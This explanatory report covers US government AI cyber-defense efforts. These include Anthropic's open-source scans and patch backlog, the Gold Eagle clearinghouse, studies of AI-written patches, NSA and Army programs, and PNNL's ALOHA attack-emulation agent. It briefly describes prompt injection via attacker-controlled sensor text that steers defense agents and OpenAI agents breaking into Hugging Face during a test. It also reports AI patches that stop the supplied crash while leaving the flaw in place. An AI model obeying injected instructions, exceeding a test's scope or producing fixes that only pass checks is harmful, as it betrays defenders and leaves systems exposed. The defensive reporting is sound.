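Switching vendors may not make code scanning much worse. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre concluded that many frontier and near-frontier models scan code about equally well if the pipeline around them is good. AISI found that every model it tried discovered something worth fixing, and it expects any recent language model to be useful to defenders. But AISI concentrated on models with the strongest cyber skills, and neither case study reports separate results for models that a government could run on its own machines.

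The hackathons also used only public code, so they avoided the hardest problem for a secret project, which is deciding which code to show a vendor. Departments will have to decide this before the center can start its planned second phase, which will add closed-source systems, more departments and more models. A classified project might have to exclude most of its code.

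## Gold Eagle and the shortage of fixes

CISA hasn't said how many of the flaws found in its Mythos scans have been repaired by agencies. Anthropic has published much more about its own scans with the same model. Those scans found far more flaws than have been repaired.

### Anthropic's open-source scans

Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview was part of Project Glasswing, which aimed to find flaws in important software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. Those scans had produced 23,019 suspected flaws by May 22, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity, and only a few of these had a patch by then.

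| Stage | High or critical flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by a security firm or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and also as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Most of these stages need human work. A security firm reproduces the flaw and reassesses its severity, then someone checks for an existing fix and writes a report. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. A few wanted unchecked reports, so the 530 appear to include 175 flaws that only the model had rated serious.

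Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before details become public, some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were already overloaded.

Later figures suggest that the 90-day window was not the main reason. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a mailing-list post by Coopersmith (2026), lists 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched as of May 22. These totals cover all severities, which is why accounts of the project give different numbers. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May 22, only 39% of those flaws had been patched more than five months later.

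Some of the unfixed reports may not need a fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check, so some may be wrong, and a maintainer may decide that a real bug is harmless in practice. But an even larger backlog has yet to reach maintainers. The models had suggested 37,966 flaws by November, and about 28,000 of them had been neither checked by an outside firm nor reported.

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) found the May data suspicious. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he complained that almost nothing was patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in reporting a large number of findings. Its dashboard now lists a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, which outsiders can check against the details once those are public. This would reveal whether Anthropic had altered a finding,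 but it doesn't prove that the flaw was serious.

Waiting for a fix is also becoming more dangerous. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes someone whose AI agents, given a rough idea of an open-source flaw, worked out how to exploit it. That person could have used the exploit well before the public patch came out.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's update. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) made different officials responsible for three groups of federal networks and gave each official 30 days to act.

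- The Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for classified and similarly sensitive systems, had to prioritize their defense.
- The Secretary of War had to do the same for his department's systems.
- CISA had to issue directives for civilian agencies and expand services that use AI for defense. It also had to help agencies, local governments and operators such as rural hospitals get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

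A classified state project would probably belong to one of the first two groups, for which the order requires only "appropriate and expeditious action."

The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to work with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. It is meant to stop participants from scanning the same code twice, confirm the flaws they find, and coordinate repairs and patch distribution. AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily.

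Under the order, the NSA's director also decides which models have strong enough cyber skills to count as "covered frontier models." Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

The order does less about the shortage of people to fix flaws. It expands a federal hiring program for security specialists but provides no new money. It directs the White House budget office to look for existing grants that could support AI vulnerability detection, but not for grants that could support repair.

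### Which flaws agencies must fix first

CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on June 10, combining and revising two older directives. The directive requires civilian agencies to rank flaws using four questions.

1. Can people reach the affected system from the public internet?
2. Is the flaw in CISA's catalog of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, meaning that attackers have already used it?
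3. Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
4. Would the attack give full control of the system, or only partial control?

A flaw that meets all four criteria must be dealt with within three days, according to Paubox, an email security company. Less urgent flaws get two weeks or two months, and the least serious can wait for the next system upgrade. At one large agency, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group.

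Suppose the image parser described earlier runs on a public website, and criminals are using a script to take over servers through it. In that case, the agency has three days. If the same parser runs on an office computer that nobody can reach from the internet, the agency has longer.

The directive helps agencies decide which patches to install first, but it can't help much when there is no patch. It also gives less priority to flaws that an AI model has just found, because flaws aren't added to the catalog until someone exploits them.

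It is too early to judge the results. Agencies had 180 days, until about December 7, to meet the new deadlines (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal use, gave suppliers until the same date to adopt matching rules (FedRAMP, 2026).

### How Gold Eagle works

The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on July 14. Morris reports in *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ to Coordinate AI Cybersecurity Defenses* that the Treasury leads it. CISA and the Department of War also take part.

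Little is public about the procedure. Suppose a bank's AI scan finds the overflow in the image parser, and the parser is an open-source library. Judging by the order and the announcement, the report would travel roughly like this:

1. The bank sends the report to Gold Eagle's central hub.
2. Staff check whether somebody else has already reported the flaw, and try to keep other participants from repeating the scan.
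3. They confirm that the flaw is real and rank it against the others.
4. The library's maintainers receive the report and write a patch.
5. Gold Eagle tells agencies and companies about the patch, and those that use the parser install it.

The hub reportedly relies on VINCE, an existing platform for reporting and coordinating vulnerabilities. Muncaster (2026), in *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, describes VINCE as a joint project of the government and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Morris calls Gold Eagle's platform newly developed, but both accounts could be right if the government built it on top of VINCE.

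The White House said Gold Eagle was already receiving reports in mid-July, but it gave no figures for reports received or flaws fixed. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether Gold Eagle has shortened the wait for a patch.

### Doubts about the clearinghouse

Several security practitioners told Muncaster that Gold Eagle was aimed at the wrong problem. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said security teams had more repairs than they could complete even before AI added to their work. He pointed out that agencies were missing mandatory deadlines for fixing flaws in CISA's catalog, which has more than 1,600 entries. He argued that better coordination doesn't create the engineers or scheduled downtime needed to install fixes.

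Gunter Ollmann of Cobalt was more positive. He thought a shared system for maintainers and infrastructure operators would fill a gap, and that less duplicate scanning would free analysts to work on repairs. But he wanted to know how the models rank severity. Justin Beals of Strike Graph said the program would matter if it also measured repairs and held someone accountable for them.

Experts were still skeptical a month later. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported in August that they considered the government's promises overblown but thought the program could help organizations decide what to patch first.

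Officials say Gold Eagle will reduce duplicate scanning and give defenders a prioritized list of repairs. This answers part of the criticism, since sorting reports takes time that people could spend on fixes. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth also promised "to relentlessly patch vulnerabilities." But the White House said the program would use the government's existing resources, so it is unclear who would write the additional patches.

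### Can AI write the fixes?

A model that can find thousands of flaws might also be able to repair them. Off-by-1 Labs, the security research team at the password-manager company 1Password, tested this on six serious flaws. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), revised after criticism, gives the results.

The flaws were in well-known software such as the Linux kernel, Chrome and the mail server Exim. All became public between late March and mid-May 2026, so the models had probably not seen the fixes in training. The team chose flaws whose official fixes changed several files, functions or code paths.

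It tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both with safeguards relaxed for vetted security work. Each model made 20 attempts at each flaw with every combination of three working environments and nine prompts. That is 540 attempts per model for each flaw, or 6,480 in total. The team excluded 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked up the official fix, leaving 6,080.

| Result | Share of patches |
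|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw without side effects | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed what the program does | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Carefully checked guidance raised the share of clean fixes only slightly, to 31%, while wrong guidance about the cause or the repair lowered it to 15%. Accurate reports from a clearinghouse would therefore help a model avoid bad patches, but most patches for flaws this complex would still fail.

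An attempt at a patch cost $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, including automated checks. At a 26% success rate, a clean fix costs roughly $8 to $11 in model use. The larger expense is working out which of about four patches is clean. The original paper, *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, argued that anyone who understands a complex flaw well enough to judge a patch could often have written the patch.

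The study has several limits, and its 26% figure is too low as an estimate for ordinary flaws. Some prompts included instructions to apply the wrong fix or not to test, and the models ran at their default effort settings. The two models also graded the patches, and people reviewed the cases where the models disagreed. A hostile critique, flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, adds that the study has no proper human comparison and that the first human fix was also defective in both projects where it could be checked.

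Trail of Bits reanalyzed the data and found that 86% of 3,067 patches blocked the attack supplied with the flaw. Wheeler notes in OpenSSF's guide *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* that Trail of Bits itself considers this figure far too generous as a measure of full repair. Trail of Bits also has a stake in the argument, because it works with OpenAI on a project to repair open-source software (Trail of Bits, *Introducing Patch the Planet*, 2026), and the 1Password paper criticizes two of that project's patches.

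Two larger studies found a similar gap between stopping an attack and repairing the flaw. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents, including those of the AIxCC's top three teams. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Northwestern University study that tested three generations of Claude models on flaws from 84 open-source projects.

| Study | Flaws | Stopped the supplied crash or attack | Passed fuller checks |
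|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password | 6, all complex | 86%, in Trail of Bits' reanalysis | 26% |
| Shen and colleagues | 213, in C and C++ | Over 97%, for the top three agents | About half |
| Northwestern, reported by Pogorelec | 112, in C/C++, Go and Rust | About 90%, for the newest model | About 61% |

Shen and colleagues describe a typical failure in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler should pack the inputs to a function into a list when there are 15 or more of them. Because of a wrong number in the compiler, it sometimes didn't, and the program crashed later when another component tried to read the missing list. The developers corrected the compiler, but the AI agent instead added a check where the program crashed. This stopped the reported crash, but a similar command could still trigger the flaw, and some commands that didn't crash could silently give wrong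 results.

All three studies have features that lower the scores. Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose proper fix was outside the functions involved in the crash, which are harder to fix than average. The Northwestern team found at least one correct fix that failed only because the agent's own test clashed with the maintainers' test file. Telling the agent how to build and test the software raised its success rate on C and C++ flaws by 20 percentage points.

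Models are also getting better at repairing flaws, as Team Atlanta found in 2026 when it retested repair on the flaws planted for the contest. A current model can probably draft a good patch for more than half of ordinary flaws, but a person still has to find the bad patches.

GAO found a broader version of this problem in November 2026. There are no widely accepted criteria for judging how well generative AI attacks or defends systems, so an agency that buys a repair tool has no standard test for it. Experts also told GAO that organizations don't share enough data. GAO listed 16 options for policymakers but did not formally recommend any of them. Two of the options are to check AI tools' output before and during use, and to require a person to authorize important actions. Both would need more of the skilled staff that agencies lack.

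### Would a closed state project have the same shortage?

A state project would probably face a much milder shortage of fixes for its own code, because it doesn't depend on volunteer maintainers. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers, users patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic says this was faster than open-source repair largely because the companies were fixing their own code. Mozilla, which also controls its own code, fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

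Some of the 2,100 patches may be bad. In the Northwestern study, a third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped a crash failed the maintainers' tests. A state project would need reviewers, but the work looks manageable. Zhang and colleagues took about a person-week to check one agent's patches for the contest's 63 flaws. At that rate, one expert could check patches for 400 flaws in six or seven weeks, although complex flaws would take longer.

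Open-source libraries are a harder problem. By November, Anthropic had reported about 4,500 flaws for which it knew of no patch, and it keeps the names of the affected projects secret until the disclosure period ends. A state project that uses those libraries may have some of these flaws without its team knowing. The team could scan the libraries itself, but it would then have to maintain any private patches.

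Isolation from the internet gives the project more time to fix flaws, because outsiders can't reach most of its systems directly. By the logic of CISA's directive, many of those flaws would be less urgent. But an insider, or an intruder already on the network, can still use them. Isolation also slows repair, since staff have to bring each outside patch in by hand and test it. If the project is training a large AI model, they may also have to interrupt the training to install the patch.

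## The NSA AI Security Center and defense networks

A classified state project would probably get much of its security advice from the NSA, which issues guidance for the government's classified and other highly sensitive networks. The agency also spies on foreign networks, so it has good reasons to keep its own tools secret. Outsiders know much more about its advice and its services for defense contractors than about its own use of AI.

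### What the AI Security Center does

General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the AI Security Center on September 28, 2023. According to Schneier's *NSA AI Security Center*, an NSA study had identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security problem. The center brought together the agency's existing work on AI security.

*AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* (Clark, 2023), an official Defense Department article, describes the center as overseeing how national security systems develop and integrate AI. Nakasone described a more modest role in remarks quoted by Breaking Defense. He wanted the center to draw on foreign intelligence and develop best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks, so that national security agencies and defense contractors could adopt AI securely. The center's published work fits his description better.

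The center is part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private industry and international partners, according to Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). DefenseScoop's *NSA opening AI Security Center* adds that the building is an unclassified facility outside the NSA's gates. This makes it easier to work with companies whose staff lack security clearances, but a classified project could not simply take its code there for help.

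The NSA has since renamed the AI Security Center the Super Intelligence Security Center. The *Super Intelligence Security Center* web page credits the agency with "decades-long SI expertise", so "SI" seems to be the new official term for AI in general, not only for machines smarter than people.

The page defines the center's field as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing." A model can learn the wrong thing if someone plants misleading examples in its training data, do the wrong thing if an instruction hidden in a document gets it to delete files, and reveal the wrong thing if a user gets it to repeat secret text. The center also aims to protect models and the software used to train them from theft and damage.

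The center and the rest of the NSA have published guidance on several of these problems.

- In May 2025, the center and its partners issued advice on securing the data that organizations use to train and run AI systems.
- In December 2025, the NSA, CISA, Australia's cybersecurity agency and others published principles for adding AI to operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines.
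- In May 2026, the NSA published guidance on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools.
- In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that Chinese companies were distilling American frontier models, which means training cheaper models on the answers of stronger ones. Anthropic had already linked about 16 million exchanges and 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese laboratories, according to The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities*.

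Nearly all of this work is about securing AI systems rather than using AI to find flaws in other software, such as the overflow in the image parser described earlier. A state project that trains AI would need the kind of advice the center gives, because its models and training data would be worth stealing. The NSA's best-documented program for finding flaws automatically is one it runs for defense contractors.

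### Test attacks on defense contractors

The NSA's Continuous Autonomous Penetration Testing program (CAPT) offers small military suppliers free penetration tests, which are authorized attacks meant to show how a real intruder could get into a network. Specialists traditionally do much of this work by hand. General Timothy Haugh, Nakasone's successor, announced an automated version in July 2024, according to Nextgov's *New NSA-powered AI tool would help industry optimize cyberdefense testing* (2024).

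The attacks are carried out by NodeZero, a product of the security company Horizon3.ai. The company also enrolls the contractors and sets up their access, as *Fortifying the Defense Industrial Base (DIB)*, its page about the program, explains. For a small manufacturer, a test might go like this:

1. The manufacturer starts NodeZero on its own network.
2. NodeZero looks for machines it can reach and tries to get into them. Suppose it logs into a printer that still has its factory password. The printer has a second password stored on it, which also opens the file server where the company keeps its technical drawings.
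3. The manufacturer learns how NodeZero reached the drawings, and changes both passwords.
4. It runs the test again. If NodeZero can no longer reach the drawings, the fix worked.

Reaching the drawings proves the weakness is real, just as reading forbidden data did in the AI Security Institute's test of its own cloud platform.

Bailey Bickley, who leads the NSA's work on defending military contractors, presented the program's first results in August 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *1000 DoD Contractors Now Covered by NSA’s Free Cyber Services Program* reports on her talk, and SC Media's *Free NSA cyber services program expands* summarizes the figures. The program grew from 200 companies at its start in 2024 to 1,000 in 2025. It found 50,000 vulnerabilities in 20,000 hours of testing, or 2.5 per hour.

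The contractors had fixed 70% of the vulnerabilities. Anthropic knew of patches for only about 12% of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects by November 2026. The two rates cover different kinds of work, since a contractor can often change a password or install an existing update in minutes, while a maintainer has to write new code. Still, the contractors' rate supports the idea that owners fix their own systems faster than volunteers fix shared software.

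About 15,000 of the vulnerabilities remained open, and the totals don't include how many of those were serious. It is also unclear from the totals how much of the result depended on AI, because an automated test can do a lot with fixed rules. CAPT had reached less than 1% of the companies in the defense industry, which the NSA puts at more than 100,000.

The NSA contributes the funding and contractor relationships, but a company owns the attack software. A state project could buy a similar product. If the project ran on an isolated network, it would need a version that works without an outside connection, and its own staff would have to bring in updates about new attack methods.

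### Project Griffin, the Army's network agents

Penetration tests show how an intruder could get into a network, but defenders also need to detect actual intrusions. The Army's network sensors produce more data than its analysts can follow, and attackers are increasingly using AI to work faster. In August 2026, the Army asked companies to help with Project Griffin, a pilot program for AI agents that read the sensor data and act against intruders (DefenseScoop, *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*, 2026).

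The Army calls the planned system the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node (IRON). IRON would act through security software, such as Microsoft Defender, that the Army can already use to control its computers. Administrators would set confidence thresholds that determine how strongly the agents may respond.

Suppose a clerk's account starts copying files from 40 computers at three in the morning. If an agent is 95% confident that this is an intruder, and the threshold for disconnecting a computer is 90%, it can disconnect the clerk's computer at once. At 70%, it might only alert an analyst. If the clerk was running an approved backup, an administrator can use an "undo" function to reconnect the computer. The Army also wants a "master kill switch" that stops the more drastic pending actions within seconds, and a complete log of everything the agents do.

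These controls are necessary because the agents will make mistakes. A software patch can wait for review, but an agent may have to respond to an intruder before anyone can check its decision. The undo function can reverse the agent's commands, but by then a unit may have spent an hour without its computers. The function also doesn't help when an agent misses an intruder who has already copied the files.

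Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said the agents would respond with a human operator, or "perhaps in the future, even autonomously." He acknowledged that autonomous agents raise legal and policy questions. Pugh considers Panoptic Junction, an older Army tool, already good at identifying possible threats. The new and riskier part of Griffin is therefore letting software act on them.

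#### Token costs

Wayne Sok, a product manager for the Army's defensive cyber work, warned companies not to offer an attractive pilot that later becomes expensive. Vendors charge for commercial models by the token, a short piece of text, so using them for continuous network monitoring can be costly.

In a hypothetical case where an agent reads 10,000 tokens to judge each alert, at $5 per million tokens, each alert costs five cents. At a million alerts a day, the cost would be $50,000 a day, or about $18 million a year. Searching a codebase for flaws is easier to budget for, because the search can stop when the money runs out.

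The Army could save money by having simple rules or a cheap model discard most alerts first. Similarly, Theori's RoboDuck in DARPA's contest sent only the most promising 20% of static-analysis reports to an expensive agent. The Army could also run a model on its own hardware. It would then pay for machines and electricity instead of tokens, and no vendor could cut off its network defense during an attack.

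#### Agents as a new target

Sok also worried that the agents would give attackers a new target. He said that if the agents had weaknesses, deploying them would leave the Army more exposed than before.

An agent that can disconnect computers is useful to an attacker who can influence it. Sensor data often includes text that outsiders control, such as file names and the contents of web requests. An attacker could hide an instruction in that text telling the agent to ignore the attack or to disconnect machines that defenders need. The NSA center's work on keeping AI systems from doing the wrong thing applies directly to this risk.

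Sok also mentioned the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. He called it a "reality check" because the damage was unintended, while the Army has to expect opponents who cause damage on purpose.

Project Griffin is one of three efforts in a larger Army program on rapid cyber defense. In the program's exercises, 15 technology companies worked through a scenario with thousands of simultaneous autonomous attacks. Army Cyber Command has also set up its own task force to build AI agents, so the Army isn't relying entirely on contractors. But the Army was still looking for suppliers for Griffin in August, and it has published no test results showing whether the agents can tell intruders from ordinary staff.

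### What is known about the NSA's use of Mythos

The NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview by April 2026, according to Axios, even though the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk. CISA got full access about two months later.

In early June, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had sent about six engineers to the NSA to help it use Mythos. *АНБ готує Anthropic Mythos для використання в кіберопераціях* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the story, says that the report relied on anonymous sources and that it was unclear whether the agency was using the model or the engineers in actual hacking operations.

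Other outlets went further. The headline of Ferreira (2026), *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, presents offensive use as already under way. The Next Web, citing TechTimes, says only that the model "could be used" against networks in countries including China and Iran. The Next Web's wording is safer because no named official has confirmed offensive use in any of these accounts.

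The most relevant report for a closed state project came from the Associated Press later in June. Intelligence agencies had run Mythos against their own classified systems, and it found vulnerabilities within hours. In *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, Constantin (2026) stresses that the agencies were probing their own defenses and that nobody claimed an outside intruder had got in. The official who described the test said Mythos had found the flaws within hours, but didn't say it had exploited them that quickly.

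The account depends on that one unnamed official and is not specific to the NSA. If it is accurate, the government found a way to use a commercial frontier model on classified systems, which would remove one of the main obstacles for a state project. The account doesn't explain whether Anthropic installed the model inside a classified network, the agencies gave the model a copy or description of their systems elsewhere, or they used some other method. Anyone planning a similar project would need to know this, and whether they would also need Anthropic's engineers on site.

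*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on June 24 that some parts of the agency could no longer use the newer Mythos 5. It is unclear whether or when they regained access. The NSA has far more money and technical staff than most state projects, yet it apparently still wanted a vendor's model and could not count on keeping it.

### The December 2026 cryptography findings

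On December 2, 2026, the NSA urged the owners of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. In a joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA credited American AI companies with discoveries that affect some of the cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat."

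Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave more details three days later. Each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government before anything became public. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so correcting the code won't remove them, and the affected systems have to switch to different algorithms. The newer post-quantum standards don't have these weaknesses.

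Neither the companies nor the government named the algorithms. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the traffic on the web, are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. Tsai (2026) quotes his analysis in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) makes the discovery less surprising. It described in July how researchers had used Mythos Preview to attack a proposed signature scheme and a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use.

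The NSA may now want more control over AI-powered cryptography research. Reuters, citing two unnamed people, reported that the agency was considering broad restrictions, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Constantin's *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (2026) says the rules could require security clearances for researchers and give the agency a "first look" at findings, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly paused their work. The NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026).

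The episode shows that private companies had models able to find weaknesses serious enough for the NSA to act on, but not whether the agency already knew about them. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that only people with access to classified information can say. The NSA claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States, and because it breaks foreign codes, it has a reason to keep a useful weakness secret. Its urgent warning would make equal sense if it had just learned of the problem or if it had known for years and became worried only once AI companies could find the weakness too.

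## National laboratories: emulating attacks and defending their own networks

The NSA publishes little about how it uses AI to defend its own networks. The Energy Department's national laboratories publish more, and some resemble a closed state project. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia work on nuclear weapons under the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), so they have classified networks, staff with clearances and very large computers. Livermore has El Capitan, the world's fastest supercomputer, and its newer Lynx machine will handle some classified work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore* (2026).

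The laboratories' classified weapons systems are on air-gapped networks, but much of the related research is not. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that AI training and data preparation often happen on less restricted systems, and that every outside partner gives attackers another possible way in. A state project that trains AI with companies' help would face the same risks.

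The most detailed public work on AI for cyber defense comes from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in Washington State, which also has expertise in industrial control systems. Its researchers have built ALOHA, an agent that uses a commercial model to re-create cyberattacks, and MERU, a tool that helps the laboratory's own security staff decide which threats to deal with first.

### How ALOHA rebuilds an attack

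When hackers break into an organization, defenders elsewhere often receive only a written description of the attack. To find out whether it would work on their own systems, they have to carry it out themselves, which is called adversary emulation. A complex attack can involve 100 steps. Rebuilding such an attack by hand can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026).

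ALOHA, short for Agentic LLMs for Offensive Heuristic Automation, does most of this work automatically. It combines Anthropic's Claude with Caldera, an open-source program from the nonprofit MITRE that runs simulated attacks. Suppose a report describes an intruder who logged in as an ordinary employee, gained an administrator's powers and encrypted the company's files. Going by the description in Axios' *National labs are quietly making breakthroughs in AI-powered cyber defense*, the process would look like this:

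1. A security analyst enters the description in plain English.
2. Claude expands it into a detailed sequence of actions.
3. Caldera carries out the actions on a test network.
4. ALOHA checks whether each action had the intended effect. If one fails, it tries something else.
5. The analyst strengthens the defenses and runs the attack again to see whether they now stop it.

IT Brew's *ALOHA tool uses GenAI to emulate adversaries* (2026) describes a demonstration in which ALOHA had to find the network address of a test computer. Its first command failed, so it got the address with a different one. The latest version of ALOHA also suggests defenses.

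NodeZero, the product in the NSA's program for contractors, looks for any way into a network. ALOHA starts from a description of an attack, so it is better suited to checking whether a network could withstand a particular criminal group. One example is the Conti ransomware gang, whose leaked playbook runs 30 to 40 pages. PNNL researcher Kristopher Willis said that a person needed 20 to 30 days to rebuild the playbook's techniques and check that they worked, while ALOHA needs about an hour. ALOHA can also handle some wrong commands in the English translation, according to SIGNAL Media's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection*.

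### The simulated water plant

PNNL operates realistic models of industrial facilities for CISA under the Control Environment Laboratory Resource program. In the summer of 2025, the ALOHA team used one of these, a model water treatment plant, to emulate an attack with more than 100 steps. Such tests are also relevant to large AI data centers, which have industrial equipment for power and cooling.

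The laboratory's news release says that defending the plant against the attack took three hours instead of weeks. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* says, more plausibly, that reconstructing the attack took three hours. It also says that the time saved is PNNL's own estimate. That estimate probably excludes the work of building ALOHA's attack tools, some of which the researchers had prepared in advance.

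One of those tools was supposed to get around User Account Control, a Windows feature that limits what programs can do without an administrator's approval. The tool failed during one run, and Claude switched to another known technique, which worked. Loc Truong, who leads the project, told SIGNAL Media that a broken network connection had prevented the download of a file the original method needed.

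This persistence saves people from fixing every failed step, but it can make the emulation less faithful. If Claude substitutes another technique for the one the real intruder used, the test no longer shows whether the defenses would stop the original. An analyst therefore has to check which actions ALOHA took. People also still have to provide the description, set the test conditions and decide how to change the defenses.

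The published results measure speed, but neither PNNL nor Anthropic reports how many of the 100 steps the plant's defenses detected, or whether changing the defenses stopped the attack on a later run. Anthropic calls the work a proof of concept. Truong wants people to try ALOHA on other types of systems next.

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against several Mexican government organizations, including a city's water and drainage utility. *AI in the Breach*, an investigation by the industrial security company Dragos, found that the attacker broke into the utility's office network and then tried to reach the systems that control its equipment.

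### ALOHA's dependence on Claude

If PNNL lost access to Claude, it would still have Caldera, its own agent scaffold and the model plant. Its staff could keep emulating attacks, but they would have to write and fix the steps by hand again.

The laboratory could probably use another model in ALOHA. IT Brew describes Claude Sonnet 4 as the model ALOHA used on the day of the demonstration, which suggests the choice is not fixed. The water-plant test also used Sonnet 4, which Anthropic no longer counts among its frontier models, so a replacement would not need to match the best model available today. But the team has published no results with another vendor's model or an open-weight one, and its prepared tools may work less well with either.

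Losing access was a real possibility in 2026. After President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, the Energy Department reviewed all its uses of it, as Salem reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026). A court paused the order in March, according to a statement from GSA, the government's purchasing agency. Truong was also worried about refusals, telling IT Brew in February that models might someday reject requests to simulate even approved attacks and that his team would then need to work out an arrangement with vendors. Anthropic's filters on Fable 5 block much security work, which suggests that his concern was justified.

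It is unclear how a classified project could use ALOHA in its current form. PNNL says the rebuilt attack runs in a "siloed, offline environment", but Claude normally runs on remote servers and needs feedback on whether each step worked. "Offline" may mean only that the test network is not connected to the real plant. A classified project would need a model inside its own network, or a safe way to send test results to one outside it.

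PNNL now plans to use ALOHA to test software patches, an idea that builds on DARPA's contest. In the image parser example, the PoV shows only that an overlong name crashes the program. ALOHA would try to turn the PoV into a working attack, run that attack on the patched parser and look for a way around the fix. This could catch patches that stop one crash but leave the flaw in place, a common problem among the contest's finalists. Willis said that the team might also have ALOHA write the fixes. The researchers would like to release ALOHA as open-source software, but they need the laboratory's approval, which they may not get.

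### MERU and the laboratory's own network

PNNL announced in March 2026 that its security operations team was using MERU (Multimodal Entity Relationship Unification) to help protect the laboratory. MERU connects public information about known threats with information about the laboratory's computers, so staff can see which threats matter to them. It doesn't carry out attacks or search code for new flaws.

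SIGNAL Media's *National Lab Makes Science and AI-Enabled Cybersecurity Move Faster* lists the four public databases that PNNL chose.

| Database | What it contains |
|---|---|
| National Vulnerability Database | More than 330,000 known vulnerabilities |
| Common Weakness Enumeration | About 1,000 categories of weakness |
| Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification | More than 500 ways of exploiting weaknesses |
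| MITRE ATT&CK | More than 250 tactics and techniques seen in real attacks |

MERU stores these entries in a knowledge graph, a network in which lines connect related items. If the image parser's flaw were public, it would have an entry in the vulnerability database. MERU would link that entry to the category of buffer overflows, then to the ways attackers exploit them. A separate private graph would show which of the laboratory's machines run the parser. Staff could then look for the attack on those machines and patch them first. MERU can also take in news reports, which may mention an attack before the databases do.

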